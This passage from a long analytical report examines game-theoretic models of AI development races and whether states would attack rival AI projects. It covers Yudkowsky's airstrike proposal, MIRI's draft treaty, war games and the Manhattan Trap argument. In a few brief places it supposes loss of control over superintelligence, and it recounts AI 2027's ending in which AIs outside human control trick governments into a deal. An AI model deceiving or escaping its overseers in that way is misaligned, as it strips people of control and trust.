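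Deep learning made the real situation more like the case of a single known site. Rendall and colleagues describe it as the dominant approach to AI for at least a decade, and it improves performance by using ever-larger amounts of data and computing power. Frontier projects therefore came to need very large data centres, which a rival can find. A more gradual takeoff would also help an attacker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will monitor American AI development closely, and a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to respond.

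More efficient software could still make smaller projects dangerous again, but a government that wanted to attack the leading projects of the 2020s would know roughly where to find them. Deterrence would be the obstacle instead. Bostrom also thought a state would be most willing to destroy a foreign project if the host had no effective deterrent, but the leading projects were now in the United States and China, which both have one.

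## 2013 to 2023: race models in which no one could attack

Two years after Shulman and Armstrong announced a model of the race, they published one with Bostrom. *Racing to the Precipice* appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Later models dealt with companies and then with states, and described the risk of accidents in more detail. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, they gave no competitor a way to damage another's project, with one partial exception.

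### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of the n teams in the model has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. (In this section c means capability, not the cost of war.) Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

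The upper limit µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where skill can differ by up to ten. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. They leave out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

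The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or full safety if that number is above 1.

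If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful, so the danger comes from races that a weak team wins. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to this gap divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

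### A worked race

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose their capabilities turn out to be 1.2 and 0.8. The formulas give the following results:

- With no information, both teams choose full safety. The stronger team wins and there is no risk of disaster.
- With private information, they choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.4. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.4, with a 40% risk.
- With public information, the weaker team drops all its precautions and scores 0.8. The stronger team can keep a safety level of only 0.4 if it wants to stay ahead, so the risk is 60%.

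The same team wins each time. The weaker team gains nothing by cutting its precautions, but it forces the leader to take more risk.

If the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.4 instead, the race is safe under public information. The weaker team could not catch up even if it took no precautions, so the leader takes full precautions. Under private information, the leader would accept a 5% risk because it could not be sure that its rival was weak.

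Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster (here µ is 2 throughout):

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but can make it safer when information is private and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat four others.

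Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. The race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. They call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. But public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

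### What a trailing team can do

The teams cannot interfere with each other, so a trailing team can affect the leader only by cutting its own precautions. It also has no opportunity to attack, because each team chooses its safety level once and the scores then decide the race.

Leaving out attacks is reasonable when modelling companies under one legal order. A company that wrecked a competitor's data centre would face prosecution and ruinous lawsuits, so it has good reason to compete by working faster. The police and the courts protect the competitor, so it does not need weapons to deter an attack. Companies can also merge or sign contracts that a court will enforce.

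States have no such protection. A model without attack fits two states only if each is sure that the other will never use force, perhaps because nuclear deterrence prevents sabotage as well as war. Armstrong and colleagues seem to have had states in mind as well as companies, since they suggested building trust "between nations and groups" as a way to lower enmity.

### Models of companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote explicitly about companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their model, two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly, and each one's payoff depends on both choices. Suppose each company gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless, while a company that is careful alone gets 0. If a company that is careless alone gets 2, each should be careful whenever it thinks its rival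 is more likely than not to be careful too. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. If a company that is careless alone gets 4 instead, each company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if companies trust each other more, or if these payoffs change in favour of care. Consumers, liability law and regulators already change them in most industries, and Askell and colleagues think this is most likely why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, and a company that made a sudden leap might escape them and even be able to undermine its competitors. But no move in their game harms a rival directly. They do mention helping a rival, citing OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with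 a safety-conscious project close to AGI and start assisting it.

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers, either companies or countries, that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. In each of a race's many rounds, safe players give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe players give up nothing and move faster. The players share a small benefit every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Unsafe players may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains, or they may be caught, in which case they get nothing for that round.

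If the prize is close and unsafe work is v times as fast, the players face a dilemma when the chance of a setback is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, the range is 33% to 78%. At 50%, two unsafe players earn on average only three-quarters of what two safe players would, but an unsafe player who meets a safe one can win the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads. Below the range, the players are collectively better off taking the risk, and above it they choose safety on their own. Han and colleagues also included a player who starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move, and who can therefore retaliate only by becoming unsafe too.

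The partial exception came a year later. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added a safe player who punishes an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher. The rival's speed can become negative, so that punishment destroys work already done. If the prize is large enough, and punishment slows both sides by the same amount and is severe enough to halt them both, safe punishers prevail over unsafe players throughout the dilemma range.

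Mathematically, this is close to an attack on a rival's project, but Han and colleagues had milder measures in mind, such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. They mention that a competitor might use cyberattacks to get ahead but don't model this. Only safe players can punish, only in response to unsafe work, and the rival never retaliates. A state that feared a rival's decisive strategic advantage might attack even a laboratory that worked safely, and it would have to expect retaliation.

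### Models of states

In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the players are two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology, and the closer that version is to the limit of the state's knowledge, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. A state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, which harms both states. Since e is below 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

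A state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, which keeps the risk low. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds the same restraint in a laggard that is only moderately hostile, unless it catches up. The danger comes from a hostile laggard with a fair chance of winning if it cuts corners now, and a race with such a laggard can be riskier than a tie. Safer technology can also make a disaster more likely overall. In one example with e = 0.3, if deploying the most powerful version available carries a risk above about 20%, the states can settle on waiting until they have mastered the technology or can use a safer version. If the risk is below about 17%, they always deploy the most powerful version they have.

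The winner might use the finished technology to coerce or attack its rival, but neither state can set back the other's research. A state can end the race early only by deploying first. Stafford and colleagues say in a footnote that the incentive to deploy early resembles the incentive for preventive attack.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the 2013 payoffs and applied them to two states. The higher score no longer guarantees a win but makes it more likely, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. When the race is not very decisive, luck matters so much that a state gains little by cutting corners, and both stay careful. When it is highly decisive, a tiny lead settles the outcome, as in the original model.

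With this change, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, but that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In other races, public information is safer, because the benefit of weak states learning that they are far behind outweighs the harm of close rivals learning that they are close.

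They cite Fearon's point that rivals may attack to stop a shift in power, but set it aside to concentrate on accidents. They argue that states have far more control over accident risk than over whether war breaks out. They also think that a winner could gain so much that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as a bargain over shares. This is a fair reason to leave bargaining out of a model of accidents, but Fearon and Powell expect bargaining to fail and war to follow when a shift in power is this sudden and large.

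*The IAEA Solution* models a peaceful deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must prefer keeping it to breaking it.

### Results that attack could reverse

Lower enmity would probably still help if states could attack each other, though perhaps less than these models suggest. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity can be high because two states are rivals or because the technology would make the winner much more powerful. Diplomacy can reduce the rivalry, but it does little to reduce the power the winner would gain, which would remain a motive for attack.

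Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge, but this advice is less reliable when rivals can attack. If several American laboratories merged, they might be less tempted to cut corners on safety to beat each other. But the merged project could also be further ahead of China's, which would give China more reason to attack it.

If the weaker team could attack, a wide gap between the teams might change from the safest situation to one of the most dangerous. In the example with capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, the leader keeps all its precautions and the weaker team gives up. But with e = 1, the weaker team's payoff is 0, the same as in a disaster, so even a poor chance of stopping the leader would be worth taking, unless an attack could lead to something worse than any outcome in the model.

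The most doubtful finding about information is that ignorance makes the race safer. In these models, a team that does not know its position in the race has less reason to cut corners. However, a state that can attack may strike on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro argue, so ignorance could cause war. Openness would prevent attacks based on false alarms, but it would also let a lagging state see when it was about to lose, which could give it a reason to attack.

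The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the difficulty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States, believing it was behind, built more of its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true strength. But it would then have had to worry that the United States, knowing it had only 4 missiles, would try to destroy them.

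## 2023 to early 2025: strikes on data centres in essays, war games and scenarios

The idea of bombing a data centre reached a wide audience in March 2023, when TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he replied that governments should stop such training worldwide and indefinitely, and enforce the ban with military force if necessary.

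### Force to uphold a ban

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every chip sold, with no exceptions, even for armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought other governments should fear a breach of the ban more than a shooting war and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should even accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Bostrom had only predicted such attacks, mainly on countries with no effective deterrent, whereas Yudkowsky recommended them even against countries that had one.

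He also told governments not to present any of this as a conflict between national interests. A government that attacks to enforce a ban objects to the AI itself, whoever builds it, and so would have to close its own data centres too, whereas one that attacks to avoid being dominated may be glad to own the same AI. Proof that a project was perfectly safe would satisfy the first government but might alarm the second even more, since a safe superintelligence would be more useful to its owner.

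The country under attack can't easily tell these motives apart. If an American missile destroyed a Chinese data centre while American companies kept training, few people in Beijing would believe the United States was enforcing a ban.

Many readers took the essay as a call for violence. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than a nuclear war that his measures might cause. He replied on Twitter (reposted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*) that politics rests on force and that honest writers admit it. He cited George Orwell, who thought that euphemisms won support for brutal policies by hiding the harm they did. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky contrasted laws with individual outbursts of violence, arguing that people can foresee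 the force behind a law and avoid it.

This answers the accusation that he was encouraging vigilantes, but it is a weaker answer to Vice, because a nuclear war would kill people who had broken no law. A commenter on a reposted copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that he would attack countries whether or not they had signed the agreement. Under another copy, a reader said they knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that hasn't attacked a member first. The reader also rejected Israel's strike on Osirak as a precedent because it was unlawful.

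### What MIRI's draft agreement allows

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. MIRI published a fuller version that November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than ten times that many by 2025. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000) into monitored sites.

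Article XII covers "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on particular facilities. A member state may take them under these conditions:

- It has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The target need not be a member.
- The action is necessary and proportionate.
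- Except in emergencies, the attacker has tried other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- It limits harm to civilians where practical and does not use the action to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims.
- It publicly explains what it is targeting and what would make it stop, as soon as security permits.
- It stops once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the owner has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

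These conditions leave a lot to the attacker's judgement. A single state can act without prior approval, because the agreement's Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. In the September draft, the council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority. In the November version, the council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so each could presumably block a finding against itself. The September draft also treats any unauthorised development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the attacker does not have to prove intent.

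Members promise not to retaliate against a protective action that meets the conditions, but this promise doesn't cover countries outside the agreement, which are probably the most likely targets. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and let the others remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still face attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues justify these attacks by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and think self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions". Most of the attacks would be preventive in the strategists' sense, so their legality is doubtful. The precedents in the draft include Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from these cases about a strike on a country that does.

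Scher and colleagues say similar agreements often leave force unmentioned. They included it because some governments may wrongly see superintelligence as a prize, and they think the prospect of attack would deter even those governments. MIRI also presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, because states that recognise the danger might attack a project even without an agreement, and inspections and dispute procedures would give them something else to try first. Abecassis has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

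The agreement might leave little time for any of these alternatives. It lets countries keep their existing chips, so a state that broke it might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI.

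### Force in a race for dominance

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, treats superintelligence as a contest the United States must win. He expected an intelligence explosion within a few years and thought the resulting weapons could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He wrote that the United States would be in an all-out race with China if it was lucky, and in an all-out war if it was unlucky.

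He worried a great deal that Chinese spies would copy the algorithms and model weights of American laboratories and so erase their lead. He wanted the laboratories to adopt security that could withstand a state's intelligence services. He also opposed building the largest clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies, partly because their governments might seize them. Scher and colleagues cite his essays as an example of a strategy to "race ahead while slowing opponents".

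Aschenbrenner feared a narrow lead mainly because of safety. A country a year or two ahead could use part of its lead to make its AI safe, whereas a country only months ahead would have to rush through the intelligence explosion. He doubted that a treaty could replace a lead, since a state that broke it might win before anyone could respond. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to get well ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Scher and colleagues also worry that a state could break a treaty and quickly pull ahead, but they rely on inspections and the threat of force to prevent it.

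His plan faces the commitment problem, because nobody could hold the Americans to this promise once they had won. The long lead that would give the Americans time to work on safety would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman developed this second objection in December 2024.

By then racing had official support, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a new Manhattan Project in November 2024. The Commission can't make policy, but it proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Such contracts would make it harder for a laboratory to persuade China that it was independent of the US government. A programme that begins with a published recommendation also gives rivals more warning than the original Manhattan Project did, since its secrecy left Germany and Japan little chance to plan an attack on it.

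### War games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported how people behaved when they acted out such a race. Their game, Intelligence Rising, usually has teams for the American and Chinese governments and for two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some choices secret. Each team has scores for soft, military and cyber power, which a facilitator uses, often with dice, to decide what happens. The race leads to "radically transformative AI", roughly AGI, and a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

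The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of them included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In their example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to success and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the technology. They give no count of such games, so the results can't be used to estimate how often trailing states turn to force.

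Before the endgame, players used military force mostly over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted towards the island mainly over chips, and used its military to seize the chip factories. This set back Western companies but generally did not stop AI progress. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, and military conflict never improved the ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, possibly because teams could do it in secret.

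They think the trailing side felt justified in attacking because no treaty guaranteed its independence once the leader had the AI. But players also attacked when the leading companies neglected safety, which is closer to Yudkowsky's reason. A government can easily have both motives, and together they can justify an attack that neither would justify alone. Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that an attack would do the attacking state 30 units of harm and would certainly stop a rival's project. If the project goes ahead, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that does the state 100 units of harm, and otherwise the rival's dominance does it 20. The expected harm from disaster alone is 20, which is too little to justify the attack. The harm from being dominated by a rival whose AI is certain to be safe is also 20. With both dangers present, the expected harm is 36 (20 from disaster,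 plus 80% of 20 from dominance), so the state attacks. The rival could prevent this attack by credibly removing either fear.

Fear of dominance was probably a stronger motive in the games than fear of dangerous AI. Facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Players who were mainly worried about dangerous AI should have been willing to delay their own.

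The games are weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged whether each attack succeeded and wrote up their impressions, so the results can't show whether an attack would work. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Giving every team scores for military and cyber power also tends to encourage teams to use that power. The game ends soon after the decisive AI appears, so a player who orders a late strike doesn't face the consequences for long. The games do show that people who know something about AI can decide on a preventive attack without a script telling them to.

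### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the US president retaliates with cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has gathered much of its computing power in one heavily guarded zone and cut it off from outside networks.

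By August 2027 in the scenario, AI systems do most AI research, and China is about two months behind. Officials in both countries believe a small gap in AI could soon become a large gap in military power. The Americans wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an enemy defenceless, and they consider physical strikes on Chinese data centres. Hawks in the Chinese Communist Party discuss drastic action against Taiwan, the main source of American AI chips.

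The leader is therefore the side that turns to sabotage, to protect a lead it thinks is too small. The follower considers cutting off the supply of chips rather than attacking the leader's computers, but this would probably come too late to stop a project already in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Neither of the scenario's two endings depends on a strike. Both include a deal between the United States and China, though in the darker ending the deal is a trick by AIs that neither government controls.

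Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the events in their story, so the failed cyberattack in it is not evidence that a real one would fail. Their explanation for the failure is plausible, since a government can guard one site better than twenty. But gathering the computers in one place also gives an enemy with missiles a single target.

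## December 2024: the argument that racing to superintelligence defeats itself

Six months after Aschenbrenner's essays, Katzke and Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap*, a reply to people who wanted the United States to race to superintelligence. The paper sets out in full why a long American lead would give China a reason to attack.

Their paper accepts its opponents' premises and draws a conclusion they would reject. One premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival, a view called defensive realism. Supporters of racing need both premises. Without the military advantage, the United States could tolerate coming second. If China didn't understand the advantage, it would have no reason to race, so the United States would have no rival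 to race against.

But if both premises hold, a Chinese government that sees the United States approaching superintelligence would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent. It would also have no way to hold the Americans to a promise of good behaviour afterwards (the commitment problem). AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, describes China's choice as permanent subordination or military action. Some American advocates have made subordination sound likely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that AI could give democracies an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese strategists think stability depends on the two powers remaining vulnerable to each other.

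A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, but such a leap would also leave rivals less time to attack, which weakens the argument. The argument is therefore strongest if rivals can see the leap coming, perhaps from the size of the data centres, and weakest if the leap surprises everyone, including the leader.

### Three ways a leader might avoid attack

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them.

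One objection is that China might not have realised that superintelligence is possible, or what it would mean. The paper replies that the United States would then have no reason to race, since the case for racing assumes that its rivals are racing too. This is a good answer to someone who wants to race purely for defence, but a weaker one to someone who expects China to realise the importance of superintelligence in a few years and wants to finish before then. However, a public American race would probably make China realise it sooner.

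The United States might also try to hide its project's progress. Katzke and Futerman think the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and recruitment of researchers would reveal it, and point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked. A government could perhaps hide the energy use by putting a data centre inside a steelworks that already uses a lot of power. Most of the signs Katzke and Futerman list would also reveal the project's existence rather than its progress, and a rival that had to guess at the progress might attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

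Finally, China might hold back because it expected to win. Katzke and Futerman reply that this would require a dangerously close race in which both countries put almost all their AI resources into superintelligence. The United States would then lack the spare time for safety that was Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a lead. But China only has to believe that it is winning, and both governments could believe this at once. In Fearon's theory such confidence can cause a war, but here it would delay war until one government discovered that it was behind.

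### If spies succeed, and if they fail

A state that is behind can steal instead of attacking, which Katzke and Futerman argue creates a dilemma for the leader. If Chinese spies can copy American research and model weights, China keeps up easily and the American lead disappears. If they can't, China has one fewer way to keep up and more reason to use force. Strict security is also expensive, may put off talented researchers, and tends to reduce the number of targets an attacker would have to hit.

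In 2025 theft looked like the more realistic outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale. A developer at the top level can withstand a foreign state's best-funded operations. They report that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and they doubt that a few months of improvements would get any company to level four or five. A competitor can also narrow the gap legally or semi-legally by training its own model on the answers of the leader's public model.

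One side of the dilemma is worse for the leader than the other. If China keeps stealing recent American weights, it stays only slightly behind, and destroying the American project would cut off its own supply. A leader with mediocre security may therefore be safer from missiles than one with excellent security. But it is safer only because it has lost most of its lead, which defeats the purpose of racing to get far ahead.

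### The trust dilemma

To show that restraint is possible, Katzke and Futerman present the race as a game between two states. Each can cooperate by not building superintelligence, or defect by racing to build it. They print these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman clearly mean to describe a trust dilemma, so the first number in each cell must be the column player's payoff, although by convention it is the row player's. A state that races alone then gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. Under the conventional reading, those two payoffs would be swapped. Each state would then do better by cooperating whatever the other did (10 rather than 0 if the other cooperated, 2 rather than 1 if it raced), so neither would need to trust the other.

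With the numbers in that order, each state does best by matching its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is better if 10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9, or about 11%. A state should therefore hold back even if it thinks its rival is 85% likely to race. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could make an agreement work even if they were far from perfect.

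The threshold is low largely because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone is worth T instead of 2, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − T). At T = 9, a state must be more than 50% sure that its rival will cooperate, and at T = 10, even a state that is certain of this has no positive reason to cooperate.

Neither state can attack in this game, and neither could the teams in the 2013 race model. The danger of war appears only as a reason for giving racers low payoffs. But the conventional reading of the table fits a world with attacks fairly well, because a state that stayed out of the race but could reliably stop a racer might well end up better off than the racer.

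### How likely would an attack have to be?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would gain little from winning the race alone, for three reasons. Its rival might attack before it finished building superintelligence. It might lose control of the superintelligence, which could threaten its survival and everyone else's. And the few people controlling the superintelligence could overpower the rest of their country and end democracy there.

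A supporter of racing would probably put a much higher value on winning. If winning is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Trust no longer helps, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back has even more to gain from racing.

The risk of attack can turn the game back into a trust dilemma, but the risk may have to be high. Suppose that winning alone is worth 30, and that a state whose rival stops it by force gets 0. If the chance of this is q, racing alone is worth 30(1 − q). Joint restraint is worth 10, so it is better only if q is above two-thirds. The threshold changes with the value of winning and the harm an attack does:

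| Value of winning alone | Chance of being stopped needed, if the racer then gets 0 | The same, if the racer then gets −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 6% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 67% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 75% |

Just above these thresholds, cooperation still requires a lot of trust. If winning is worth 30 and the chance of being stopped is 70%, racing alone is worth 9, and a state must be more than 50% sure that its rival will cooperate. The chance of being stopped would have to be about 93% to bring the required trust back down to 1/9.

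The other two dangers lower the chance of being stopped that the argument needs. If the winner has a 20% chance of losing control and a separate 20% chance of losing its democracy, and either outcome is worth 0, then winning is worth 19.2 on average instead of 30. The chance of being stopped then has to exceed only 48%, though that is still a demanding requirement. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why a rival might attack, but they don't estimate how likely an attack is or how often one would succeed. Their evidence about behaviour comes partly from the Intelligence Rising war games, whose organisers didn't count the attacks.

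A state that cares only about survival would stop at a much lower risk of attack. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. The example leaves out the risk of attack. If an attack would be just as disastrous, stopping would become the better choice once going ahead carried about an 11% chance of attack. This threshold is far below two-thirds because the state gains nothing from winning except safety. The threat of attack is therefore more likely to deter a government that races out of fear than one that wants to dominate the world.

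### Whose interests, and whose beliefs?

Defensive realism assumes that governments are fearful, and offensive realists would disagree. A race could also be bad for a country's citizens but good for its leaders, if the leaders value dominance for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman could answer that most officials would also lose power if a handful of people controlled a superintelligence. But that would do little to deter officials who expected to be among the handful.

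A similar problem is that the game treats each country as a single player, but an AI company can profit from moving fast even if its country would be better off with restraint. The American government would have to restrain its own companies before it could offer China restraint.

Another objection is that rivals may not believe the premises. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains only theoretical, which would make them less likely to go to war over it. Katzke and Futerman would reply that there is then no race to win. That reply works if beliefs stay as they are, but a sceptical government could change its mind late, when AI was visibly speeding up its rival's research, and might then see force as the only option that would still work in time.

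Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the number of people racing to build AI doesn't show that racing is good for them. She imagines cities hurrying to drag giant wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside by watching other cities hurry. Her analogy is about the danger from the AI itself, but it also supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that governments may race against their own interests. Such mistakes are also a problem for Katzke and Futerman, because the case for a stable agreement assumes that governments are rational, and governments that misjudge whether to race can also misjudge whether to attack or keep an agreement.

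### How much enforcement would an agreement need?

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centres that broke a ban. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably be unnecessary. They argue that if each state trusts its rival even a little, neither gains by breaking the agreement, and fear of the war a race would bring "may be enforcement enough". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with much of their case against racing, but think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point and say few people have made concrete proposals.

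Who is right depends mainly on the value of winning alone. If it is 2, a state that breaks the agreement hurts itself, and inspectors only have to reassure each state that the others are complying. If it is 30, sanctions would have to reduce the violator's payoff by more than 20, which is twice the value of joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake.

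Fear of war can also enforce an agreement, but only if a violator believes that others would attack. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore proposes an agreement that relies on the threat of force without stating it, whereas MIRI's draft specifies when a member may use force. AI Frontiers comes closer to stating the threat by urging President Trump to take a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad.

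Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control works best for technology that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian products and that has not spread through the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Keeping the training computers away from those that run military AI would also limit what inspectors learn.

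They concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder. The distinction between a superintelligence project and ordinary AI has also become less clear since they wrote, because the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on are ordinary commercial products. If superintelligence comes from steady improvement of such products, an agreement would have to limit how far they could improve, and the economy would come to depend on the products just below that limit.

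### The wider case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how supporters of racing see the situation, and change the payoffs step by step until they reach a trust dilemma. These are one state's payoffs at each step:

| Step | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
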